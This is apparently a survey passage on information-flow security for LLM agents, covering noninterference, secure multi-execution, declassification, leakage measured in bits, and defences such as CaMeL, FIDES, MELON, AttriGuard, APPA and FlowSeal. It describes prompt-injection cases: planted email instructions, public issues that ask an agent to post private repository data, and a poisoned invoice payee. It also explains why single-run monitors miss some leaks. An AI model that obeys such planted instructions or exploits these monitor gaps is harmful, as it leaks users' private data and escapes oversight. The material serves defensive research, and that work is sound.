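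The near-perfect score is weak evidence that the label checks work. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs tool calls that would never appear in the code for the user's task. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. Most of the protection seems to come from writing the plan before reading anything untrusted.

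### Agents that remember

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, but a personal assistant keeps information between tasks. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday, including an account number chosen by an attacker. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Even if the agent ignores any planted instructions, paying the invoice sends the money to the attacker.

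In *SPA*, a model writes a complete plan in a restricted language, and the harness checks the labels along every branch of the plan before running any tools. Checking every branch catches implicit flows. Because the check comes first, a rejection reveals nothing about the data that the tools would have returned. The system stores results with their labels, and later planners see only descriptions of the results. The account number is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and the harness rejects the payment if the policy requires a trusted one.

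With gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, the label checks reduced completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and attack success from 0.4% to zero. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. As with CaMeL, few attacks succeeded even without label checks. The longer tasks are also a weak test of delayed attacks like the one with the invoice, because attack success was only 0.6% even when the label checks were off and later planners could see the stored data itself.

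### Labels in working products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. By June, Microsoft had also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. GitHub's tool server can now label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. With these labels, the harness can stop a known attack in which a stranger uses a public issue to ask the agent to post the contents of a private repository.

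These labels are coarse. If an employee pasted a stranger's text into a private repository, the server would label it trusted. Coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft writes that Copilot CLI does not yet handle every GitHub tool, or any tools from other servers. A separate gateway can add labels to other servers, but somebody has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and choose a policy for it.

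An open-world agent will come across tools that nobody has labeled. Microsoft suggests cautious defaults, such as labeling all output from a tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted and all output from a tool that requires a login as private. These defaults make a wrong label less likely to undermine the proof, but they also make the harness block more calls that users want.

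## Comparing executions instead of watching one

A label check follows one run of an agent and cannot determine what the agent would have done with different secrets, so it blocks many harmless actions as a precaution. A more direct approach is to run the agent again with different secrets and compare the results. A tester can do this before anyone uses the agent, or the harness can do it whenever the agent acts. Comparing runs can also expose the implicit flows that FIDES allows.

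### Why one run is never enough

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set. "The system may not write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because an inspector can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of its members. An example unrelated to secrecy is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

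A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k finite traces and cannot be undone by extending those traces. The two-run condition for deterministic programs is 2-safety because two runs that start with the same low data and end with different low data are enough to refute it.

A single run can't show that a program violates noninterference, because a violation is a difference between runs. Suppose Ines's assistant declines to move her Tuesday appointment. An assistant that never moves anything would have sent the same reply. Even a reply that mentions the hospital doesn't prove a violation, since a very odd program might write that sentence whatever the calendar contains. Anyone who saw the reply would be right to worry, but only because they assume the assistant would have written something else if the calendar were different.

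Verifiers can prove 2-safety properties with tools built for single runs. A standard way is to take two copies of the program, rename the variables in one, and treat the pair as a single program. "The low results agree" is then an ordinary trace property of the pair. This method does not work for every definition of noninterference. Generalized noninterference, meant for systems that can behave in more than one way, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite set of observed runs can refute this, because the missing run may not have happened yet.

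### What a monitor of single runs can detect

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. Its main example is a scheduling assistant much like Ines's, whose offers are allowed to depend on when its user is free but not on why she is busy at other times.

For a run $t$, let $\mathrm{low}(t)$ be the stated purpose and other low inputs, $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ the private context that the agent may read, and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ what it discloses. A function $D$ keeps only the context that the purpose authorizes, which here is whether each slot is free. Another function, α, keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reasons given. The purpose condition requires, for every two runs $t$ and $t'$,

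$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

If $D$ keeps nothing and α keeps everything, this is ordinary noninterference. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the two functions can take substantial human judgment.

They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this condition. Each run satisfies the condition when taken alone, so any alarm would be false, and such a monitor never raises one. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so using a more capable model as the monitor would not help.

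The theorem is less damaging to monitors than it sounds, because under it, every alarm about a single run counts as false, even when the agent does leak. A second theorem avoids this problem by considering the agent's probabilities. Suppose the monitor sees which slots are free and what the agent offers, but not the private reasons. A safe agent and a leaky one could both produce whatever the monitor sees, so whether or not it raises an alarm, it would be wrong about one of them.

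A monitor that watches only one run can still guarantee a form of noninterference if it accepts some false alarms. LLMbda's interpreter does this by also stopping some programs that would have leaked nothing. Other failures can be detected without comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task where each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every such failure without blocking any of the harmless control runs.

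### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether language models can spot a violation of the purpose condition. They used a program without a language model to construct two runs with the same free slots. In one run, a busy slot hides an ordinary meeting and the agent offers slot 10. In the other, the busy slot hides a confidential interview and the agent offers slot 11. Nine models then judged ten variants of this scenario three times each, first one action at a time and then with both runs in view.

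When the models judged one action at a time, eight of the nine blocked nothing in any of the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three, but it also blocked something in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine always blocked an action that openly forwarded data to an outsider, so leniency alone doesn't explain these results. When the models saw both runs, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

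The experiment illustrates the theorem well, but it is weaker evidence that paired judging would work in practice. The judges received the second run, whereas a deployed monitor would have to produce it. Pandey and colleagues also do not report how often the judges flagged pairs of harmless runs. That rate matters because an agent that picks randomly between two free slots, without looking at the reasons, will often produce a pair just like the one in the test.

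### One copy for each level

A harness can also use several runs to prevent leaks, without having to decide whether a difference between them is suspicious. This is the idea of secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens proposed in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). It runs one copy of the program for each security level, under these rules:

1. When a copy asks for an input that its level may not see, it receives a default value, such as a blank.
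2. When it asks for an input at its own level, it reads the real value.
3. When it asks for an input from a lower level, it waits until the copy at that level has read the value, and then reuses it.
4. When it tries to write an output, the write takes effect only if the output is at exactly its own level. Otherwise, the copy skips the write and continues.

With two levels, only the low copy can write anything that the restricted observer sees, and it never receives a secret. Noninterference therefore holds for any program. If the harness also runs the low copy first and never makes it wait for the high copy, the observer also learns nothing from timing or nontermination. Devriese and Piessens prove this for a small deterministic language.

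They also prove that secure multi-execution doesn't change the behavior of a program that already satisfies noninterference, provided its ordinary run finishes. Label checks don't offer this guarantee. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that all known ways of enforcing noninterference without changing how secure programs behave run several copies of the program.

### Two copies of Ines's assistant

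Suppose Ines's calendar and emails keep their earlier labels, and her assistant also writes private notes to her, which are labeled high. A stranger asks to meet on Tuesday at two, when Ines has a haircut.

The low copy receives the email, the busy hours and the word "busy" in place of every private detail. It replies that Tuesday is taken and offers Thursday at ten, and the harness sends this reply. The high copy receives the same email and the full calendar. It drafts a reply offering to move the haircut, but the harness discards the draft because replies are low outputs. It also writes a note telling Ines that she could move the haircut if she wants the meeting, and the harness delivers the note. If the haircut were an oncology appointment, the high copy might write a different note, but the low copy would receive the same inputs, so the stranger could learn nothing about the appointment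 from the reply.

In Microsoft's inbox example, running a separate copy of the agent for each correspondent would keep Priya's email out of the reply to Marco, but an inbox with ten correspondents would need at least eleven copies, counting one for the user. Devriese and Piessens ran two copies of JavaScript programs in parallel on a dual-core computer, which usually increased running time by 2% to 25% and memory use by 50% to 100%. Copies of an agent would add more overhead because each makes its own calls to a language model.

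Secure multi-execution does not help with useful actions that depend on private facts, such as ordering the medicine. Even in the calendar example, Ines has to read the note and answer the stranger herself if she wants to move the haircut.

### Telling a leak from sampling noise

A tester who compares two runs of a random agent will often find a difference that the secret didn't cause. Using the same random seed for both runs removes some of this noise, but not all. For example, an agent could offer two slots equally often under both calendars, but a particular seed could lead to a different slot under each. So the tester has to estimate how often the agent makes each offer under each calendar.

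Suppose the assistant offers Thursday in 50% of runs when the Tuesday appointment is a haircut, and in 60% when it is oncology. The tester wants a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4\right)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

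where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for that significance level and power. The tester therefore needs about 770 runs in total for one email and one pair of appointments. To distinguish 50% from 51%, the tester would need about 39,000 runs in each condition. Pandey and colleagues prove the general point that no finite sample can settle with certainty whether an arbitrary agent's disclosures depend on the secret.

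Even a statistically significant difference may not be a leak. Pandey and colleagues ran 80 trials of a scheduling task with Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying only the hidden reason for a busy slot. Their first analysis found a significant difference between the two conditions, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both. Their software was counting a word, and so had picked up an incidental difference in phrasing. After correcting this, they found no leak, though 80 trials of one task could easily miss leaks elsewhere.

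Secure multi-execution is less affected by noise because it doesn't have to detect anything. However randomly the low copy behaves, it can't reveal secrets it never received. Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to random programs, although they left the proof for later work. The copies may still contradict each other, for instance if the high copy tells Ines that it offered Thursday when the low copy offered Friday. The harness can prevent this by showing the high copy what the low copy sent, since low data may flow upwards.

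### Default values that mislead a model

The default value is a bigger problem. If a program already satisfies noninterference, its low outputs don't depend on the secrets, so replacing the secrets with blanks cannot change them. But a language model's response may depend on anything in its prompt, including a blank. The low copy of Ines's assistant might treat an untitled appointment as a mistake and offer the slot to somebody else. A realistic fake title, such as "Dentist", would avoid that, but the assistant might then falsely tell a correspondent that Ines is at the dentist.

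*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a defence against prompt injection. The defence reruns an agent without the user's request, keeping only the results of its tool calls. The model sometimes treated those results as examples to imitate and made arbitrary new calls. Replacing the request with a neutral prompt and adding two sample conversations reduced these errors.

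For conventional programs, *Asymmetric Secure Multi-Execution* proposes a way to generate a low copy that can handle missing inputs. The method analyzes the program's code to find every intermediate result that a missing input would affect. This could be useful for the harness, but a language model has no such code to analyze, so the designer would have to write defaults that look ordinary and then test whether the low copy behaves sensibly.

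### Actions that cannot happen twice

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset a system at any time and start a new run. Nobody can reset Ines's correspondents after the assistant has emailed them. A tester can use a simulated mailbox, but the results depend on how well the simulated people resemble real ones.

Secure multi-execution avoids duplicate actions because only one copy may write to each output. But some tools, such as a booking service, both act on the world and return a result, and Devriese and Piessens treat these as inputs with side effects. The low copy makes the booking, and the high copy waits for the confirmation and reuses it.

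This works if both copies request the same booking. But the high copy's input shows that Tuesday's appointment is only a haircut, so it may try to book Tuesday while the low copy books Thursday. Under the strict rules, the high copy would wait forever for a confirmation. A looser harness could give it the Thursday confirmation instead, but the high copy would have to interpret an answer to a request it never made. Devriese and Piessens prove that such mismatches cannot occur for a conventional program that satisfies noninterference and finishes, but there is no similar guarantee for a language model.

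### Defences that run the agent again

Some recent defences compare runs, mostly to detect prompt injection. MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request masked. If a tool call in the normal run closely resembles one from the masked run, the user's request probably did not cause it, so MELON flags a possible attack. Combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, MELON reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, with utility at 68.72%.

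*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request in the second run and instead weakens anything in the tool results that might act as an instruction. If a proposed call disappears or changes substantially in that run, the harness blocks it. This is close to testing noninterference for integrity, since it checks whether untrusted data changed the action. The harness compares the runs before executing the call, so no call is executed twice. To tolerate noise, it compares the intent of the calls, not their exact wording.

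Small differences between two runs can also accumulate until later steps are no longer comparable. Devriese and Piessens point out this weakness in TightLip, an older system that ran a lookalike of any process with access to confidential files and compared what the two did. AttriGuard avoids this problem by copying the original history into the second run at every step. But any influence already in that history then appears in both runs, so the comparison cannot reveal it.

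AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and reduces task completion by about 3%. No attack from a fixed set succeeded against it, but attackers who knew the defence and could optimize against it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5. He et al. acknowledge that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

Neither defence varies the user's private data while keeping everything else the same, so neither would detect an assistant that offers to move haircuts but not oncology appointments. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six other designs, including FIDES and CaMeL, and found none that compares two runs with the same purpose. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes paired comparisons in testing and defines a form of noninterference for agents that permits some leakage. *PACE* (2026) uses probabilistic noninterference only as a yardstick, "not a property we claim", and assumes that a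 defender cannot list every context in which an agent may run.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) allows useful disclosures by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if planted instructions never let an attacker tell apart two possible values of the private data that the reference agent would have kept indistinguishable. In one example, a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email orders the agent to send the calendar, obeying reveals no more than a genuine request would have. If the email also gets the agent to include a password reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

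Dongol used machine-checked proofs to determine whether each of 25 small example agents meets this definition. The reference agent needs a plan that a trusted planner fixed before the agent read anything untrusted. The definition therefore does not cover agents whose model chooses every call during the run, as in the basic loop that Costa and colleagues describe.

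## Allowing named releases of information

Dongol's reference agent allows useful disclosures by showing what a well-behaved agent would have disclosed. An older method writes the permitted disclosures into the definition of noninterference itself. The designer names a function of the secret data, and the program may reveal the function's result but nothing else about the data. This responds directly to the argument from usefulness, because Ines's assistant no longer has to behave identically for every possible calendar, only for calendars that give the same result.

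### The two-run condition with a licence

Sabelfeld and Myers (2004), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call this property delimited release. Let $f$ be the function that the program may reveal. With μ and ν again standing for two starting memories and μ′ and ν′ for the final ones, the condition for runs that finish is

$$\mu \sim_L \nu \;\wedge\; f(\mu) = f(\nu) \;\Rightarrow\; \mu' \sim_L \nu'$$

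If the designer names several functions, the condition applies only when the two runs agree on all of them. With no named function, the condition is ordinary noninterference. A program that satisfies noninterference also satisfies delimited release for any choice of $f$, because it reveals nothing secret. The purpose condition that Pandey and colleagues test on scheduling agents has the same form.

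Ines could allow her assistant to reveal two functions of her calendar, which hours are busy and whether she is willing to move each appointment. The assistant may then offer to move a haircut and decline to move an oncology appointment, which plain noninterference forbade. If two versions of her calendar differ only in whether Tuesday's immovable appointment is oncology or a court hearing, the assistant's replies must still be identical. The shopping agent could be allowed to reveal that an order is due. It must then place the same order for two users who have the same order due but different bank balances.

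An onlooker who sees the medicine order still becomes 38% confident that the user has the condition. Delimited release limits what the agent's behavior depends on, but not what people infer from the released value. Those inferences have to be considered when deciding what release to permit, whether the permission comes from the user or from the norms of a social context.

### An average that gives away one salary

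Suppose a payroll program has a licence to publish the average of three salaries. The program below uses a `release` statement to publish the average, but first overwrites two of the salaries with Ada's:

```
ben = ada;
cleo = ada;
avg = release((ada + ben + cleo) / 3);
```

The next table compares it with an honest program that leaves out the first two lines. The example follows one by Sabelfeld and Myers, with different figures.

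| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Honest program publishes | Overwriting program publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Run 2 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The true average is the same in both runs, so the published figure must be the same too. The honest program meets this requirement, but the overwriting program fails because it publishes Ada's salary. A checker that only checked whether the data left through the `release` statement would have accepted both. The condition rejects the overwriting program because, as Lux and Mantel (2009) explain, the licence refers to the value of the expression in the initial state, before the program changes anything.

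Sabelfeld and Myers call this kind of abuse laundering. Their type system prevents it by rejecting any program that changes a variable before using it in a release. This rule is stricter than necessary. For example, a program may be allowed to reveal a secret number but first replace it with a value that records only whether the number is odd or even. Releasing that value reveals less than the program is allowed to reveal, but the type system still rejects the program.

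Repeating a permitted release can also reveal more than was intended. In another of their examples, a shop is allowed to learn whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough money for an item. A program that repeats this comparison with well-chosen prices can work out the balance one binary digit at a time, and ten comparisons are enough for any whole number below 1,024. Delimited release rejects the program because any two balances that both cover the original price must look the same to the shop.

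The definition treats everything named as released, so it cannot express a choice between releases. For example, Ines could not use it to let her assistant reveal either Tuesday's hours or Thursday's but not both. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest adding such either-or policies.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort definitions of permitted release by whether they restrict what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. Delimited release restricts what a system releases, and the payroll program shows how that restriction can fail.

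They illustrate a failure to control who decides what is released with a shop that may log up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, so someone who can pick a different four on each of four purchases can collect all 16 without exceeding the limit. One remedy is to record an owner in the data's label and let only the owner release the data. This becomes harder when several people have a claim to the data, as Ines and Tomas both do on the entry about his job interview. *Decentralized Delimited Release* calls declassification "particularly intriguing" when control is decentralized.

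A policy about where information is released might require all secret data to pass through one component, which checks and records each release. The policy is violated if another component publishes the data directly. Delimited release would still allow this, provided the published value is a licensed one. Sabelfeld and Sands show this with a program whose release statement is in a branch that never runs, while an ordinary assignment publishes the same value. For Ines, the equivalent would be a calendar plug-in that sends her busy hours straight to a website, without the release appearing in the assistant's record of disclosures.

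Timing matters when somebody sells information. A vendor may release a software key only after receiving payment, so a program that sends the right key to the right customer before then has released it too early.

Controlling only one of these aspects leaves the others open. Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore argue in *Localized Delimited Release* for combining controls, and they combine control over what information is released with control over where it is released.

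Under delimited release, permission to publish the encrypted version of a file can also allow an assistant to publish the file itself. If different files always have different encrypted versions, two runs that agree on the encrypted version also agree on the file, so the definition accepts a program that publishes the unencrypted file. Sabelfeld and Sands attribute this to the definition ignoring how hard it is to recover a secret from the released value.

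### Releases that outsiders cannot trigger

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to deal with attackers who exploit a system's permission to release things. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a program like this one, where `z` is secret and `y` is public:

```
if (x) y = release(z);
```

An attacker who can set `x` decides whether the release happens, and one who can get another secret copied into `z` decides what is released. The release is robust if the attacker can do neither.

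If an attacker who only watches cannot tell two secrets apart, an attacker who also interferes must not be able to either. Testing this takes four runs, one for each secret with and without the interference. If this condition holds, a reviewer only has to consider what the system releases when nobody is attacking it.

Robustness does not limit what information a program releases. A payroll program that publishes every salary each month is robust as long as outsiders cannot affect what it publishes. Robustness is also too strict for Ines's assistant. A stranger who asks about Tuesday and not Wednesday affects which hours the reply reveals, so the release is not robust.

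Myers and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable systems fail the property for reasons like this. They relax it by allowing endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted and which LLMbda also uses. Under the relaxed property, called qualified robustness, outsiders may influence a release only through endorsed data. The assistant's designer could endorse the day a stranger asks about in an email and nothing else in that email.

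Microsoft uses robust declassification in an example policy for agents that send messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. Before the harness sends a message to a channel, it goes through these steps:

1. If everything that influenced the call is trusted, it sends the message.
2. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and sends the message if all of them may already read the content.
3. If some of them may not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

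An instruction planted in an email therefore cannot release information to new readers unless the user approves. The policy protects less against the model's own mistakes, because the harness does not check the readers in a trusted context. If the model picks the wrong channel there, the message goes out. Microsoft itself recommends designing agents on the assumption that a model's mistake can cause anything a user's request can.

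### Licences for free text

These definitions suit a salary average because a programmer writes the released expression into the program. The designer of Ines's email assistant can still specify that the emails may depend only on her busy hours, but no line of code computes those hours and releases them. The model reads her calendar entries and writes a whole message, and someone or something must determine whether the message reveals more than the hours.

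Banning words is not enough to control what an agent releases, because a filter that blocks "oncology" lets "the cancer clinic" through. Sabelfeld and Sands require a definition of secure release to give the same verdict when part of a program is replaced with an equivalent part, and a word filter fails the analogous test for sentences.

Writing the licences is also a problem. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out that a model chooses an agent's behavior anew for each task, so somebody would have to write new endorsements each time. Dongol instead extends the comparison with a reference agent from secrecy to integrity. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the agent may do anything that the reference agent would do for some possible invoice. A second payment fails this test, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. Paying somebody else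 in response to an instruction added to the invoice passes, because the invoice could have named that person as payee. The designer does not have to list exceptions, but the test accepts any weakness that the reference agent shares.

### Rulings, sanitizers and forms in APPA

*APPA* keeps permitted releases as specific as possible. As in FIDES, labels only become more restrictive as the agent reads, so after it opens a confidential personnel file, no further reading can restore its permission to email the whole company. APPA therefore provides several ways to continue:

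- A ruling approves one exact call, with the recipient and content filled in. It changes no labels and does not carry over to the next call.
- A sanitizer replaces data with a cleaned version, such as a personnel file without the personal details.
- A cast assigns a label to data from a tool that nobody has labeled, up to a limit set in advance.
- A child branch reads sensitive or untrusted data in a copy of the conversation and returns only a result, so the main conversation keeps its label.

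In one test task, the agent must look up a new employee's onboarding buddy in a confidential file and email the buddy's name, but no other personal information. A sanitizer makes this possible because the permitted release is a single name.

A child branch can return its result on a form that the main agent fixed before the branch read anything. The form allows yes-or-no answers, numbers within a range and choices from closed lists, but no free text. This restores something close to a fixed expression. A misled branch can still give a wrong answer, and even a correct answer reveals something about the data it is based on. APPA leaves it to the deployer to decide whether the result counts as trusted and who may read it.

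The authority that issues a ruling can be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model. Each has a mandate that limits what it may approve. The agent's own model cannot forge a ruling or change the call after approval, but a model acting as the authority can make mistakes within its mandate. *APPA* therefore claims authorized and audited release, "not general noninterference".

The evaluation covers 6,600 episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes where APPA's checks were on. In those episodes, the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and 88% to 90% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios built to test APPA's mechanisms. Similar agents without enforcement completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks on Bench-Corp, and attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of their episodes.

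Much of the work completed with Luna depends on having ways to continue after a block. Its completion rate on Bench-Corp fell to 35.0% when refusals no longer came with suggested remedies, and to 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so blocking alone would have been as safe but far less useful.

Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let some attacks through, but their policies did not encode several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general. The count of zero successful attacks in 1,320 episodes would only rule out success rates above roughly 0.2% even if the episodes were independent, and they repeat 44 task designs. The guarantees also assume that somebody has described every tool accurately.

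### A model as the judge of each release

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) let a model judge ordinary prose. Many privacy defences instruct the agent's own model to recognize improper disclosures. Shim and colleagues object that the person asking for the information controls much of the conversation in which the model makes that judgment.

Their design, FlowSeal, moves the decision out of the conversation. It registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted readers, and tracks which records the agent has read. The harness intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For other recipients, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed message, but not the conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". The agent can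 also ask a record's owner for consent.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the separate model that checks messages wrongly answers "safe". The proof guarantees that the check takes place, but not that the model answers correctly, which is the harder problem. In delimited release, a reviewer can read the licensed function and work out what it reveals. Under FlowSeal's rule, a message may not reveal anything derivable from a protected record, even by confirming or denying it, and the only evidence that a model applies this rule correctly is empirical.

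The rule is also stricter than most licences. If Ines's calendar entries are protected records, then "Tuesday is taken" derives from one, and a judge applying the rule literally should block it. To allow this release, her designer would have to register only the reasons for her appointments, not the hours. The judge also does not compare runs, so it can miss implicit flows such as a refusal to move one particular appointment.

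In three new tests, an agent prompted to verify identities and wait for consent leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of sensitive items, while an agent with FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3%. Across all eight kinds of attack, the agent with FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3%. These tests leave out prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Runs with FlowSeal were about 37% slower than runs without defences.

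Shim and colleagues also replaced the judge with fixed answers, which shows how much depends on it. The leakage figures here come from one of the three new tests, and the completion figures from separate harmless tasks:

| Answer for unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always blocked | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always safe | 24.9% | 79.4% |

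Always blocking reduces the agent's usefulness this much partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for consent. Even so, the model evidently separated harmless messages from harmful ones well enough to preserve most of that usefulness.

FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was the right thing to do. In another test, the recipients had legitimate requests and the owners of the information would consent if asked. Agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often and passed on 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with four prompt-based defences. An assistant like this would keep Ines's secrets, but it would also withhold many things she wanted it to pass on.

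Shim and colleagues report that the judge's main weakness is paraphrase, as it can miss sensitive facts in reworded or compound sentences. Their trial on live Gmail and Notion accounts could not measure this weakness because it counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word. In that trial, FlowSeal leaked nothing, while an existing defence leaked 34.7% of items.

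## Limiting how much information leaks

A designer can license an agent to reveal certain facts, but has no reliable way to check whether free text stays within that licence. The designer could instead limit how much information a message reveals, whatever it is about. Lampson reasoned similarly when he estimated that a restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Noninterference is the special case where the limit is zero, and an agent that has to act on private facts gets a small limit above zero.

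Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* describes two ordinary systems that must leak some information. An election must publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker must reject wrong guesses, which reveals to the guesser what the password is not. Limiting the size of a leak is useful only if a small measured leak means a small danger, which depends on how we measure the leak and who is sending the information.

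### Measuring a leak in bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much an observer learns about a secret from a system's output. It describes the system as a channel, a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret, so every row adds up to one.

One example is the version of Ines's assistant that offers Thursday more often when her Tuesday appointment is oncology than when it is a haircut. If it otherwise offers Friday, the channel is:

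| Tuesday's appointment | Offers Thursday | Offers Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oncology | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under noninterference, the two rows would be identical.

The traditional measure of a leak is mutual information, which is based on Shannon entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about a secret as the average number of bits needed to transmit it. If $\pi_x$ is the probability of secret $x$ before the observer sees anything (the prior), the entropy is $\sum_x \pi_x \log_2(1/\pi_x)$. Mutual information is the entropy before the observer sees the output minus the average entropy afterward.

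Smith shows that this measure can rank two programs in the wrong order. In his example, the secret is a whole number from 0 to 65,535, with every value equally likely. One program publishes the number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise publishes 1. The other always publishes the number's last three binary digits.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of then guessing the number in one try |
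|---|---|---|
| Publishes multiples of eight | about 2.2 bits | about 12.5% |
| Publishes the last three digits | 3 bits | about 0.01% |

Going by mutual information, the first program leaks less, yet it gives away the whole secret one time in eight.

Smith therefore bases his measure on the chance of guessing the secret in one try, which he calls its vulnerability. Write $C_{xy}$ for the table's entry for secret $x$ and output $y$. The vulnerability before and after the output is

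$$V(\pi)=\max_x \pi_x, \qquad V(\pi,C)=\sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{xy}$$

and the min-entropy leakage is $\log_2$ of the second divided by the first. By this measure, the first program leaks about 13 bits and the second 3. If Ines's two possible appointments are equally likely, her assistant's offer raises an onlooker's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 55%, a leak of about 0.14 bits.

The leak depends on the prior, which a designer seldom knows. Capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest leak under any prior. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, give the formula for min-entropy leakage:

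$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x C_{xy}$$

One adds up the highest entry from each column and takes the logarithm. For the calendar, the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which again gives 0.14 bits. No entry can exceed one, so the sum cannot exceed the number of columns. A system with $n$ possible outputs therefore leaks at most $\log_2 n$ bits, however it works inside. This limit applies to the outputs taken together, unlike differential privacy's ε, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

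### Ten offers from the calendar assistant

Suppose Ines has three free slots this week, and her assistant offers one of them in a sentence whose wording is otherwise fixed. Which slots are free doesn't depend on the reasons for her other appointments, but the assistant's choice among them might. The assistant can make only three different offers, so its offer reveals at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits about those reasons. This limit holds even if the model is malicious or nobody understands it.

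The leaks add up, though. Ten such offers have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences, or about 15.8 bits, which is enough to single out one resident of a town of 59,049.

The actual leak may be far below this ceiling. Smith compares ten yes-or-no password checks, which can separate only 11 cases because each wrong guess rules out a single password, with ten questions of the form "is the secret larger than this?", which can separate 1,024, as in the attack on the electronic wallet. By his measure, each answer leaks one bit in both cases, and he acknowledges that this raises concerns about how leaks combine. A designer who doesn't know how the answers will relate to each other has to assume that the leak reaches the ceiling.

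The 1.58-bit limit also depends on the sentence being fixed. If the assistant could choose among 100 wordings, there would be 300 possible messages and the limit would rise to about 8.2 bits. If the assistant may decline to answer, silence counts as another possible message. For free text, the number of possible messages is so large that counting them gives no useful limit. But an assistant confined to the fixed sentence could not mention that Thursday's meeting would have to be by phone.

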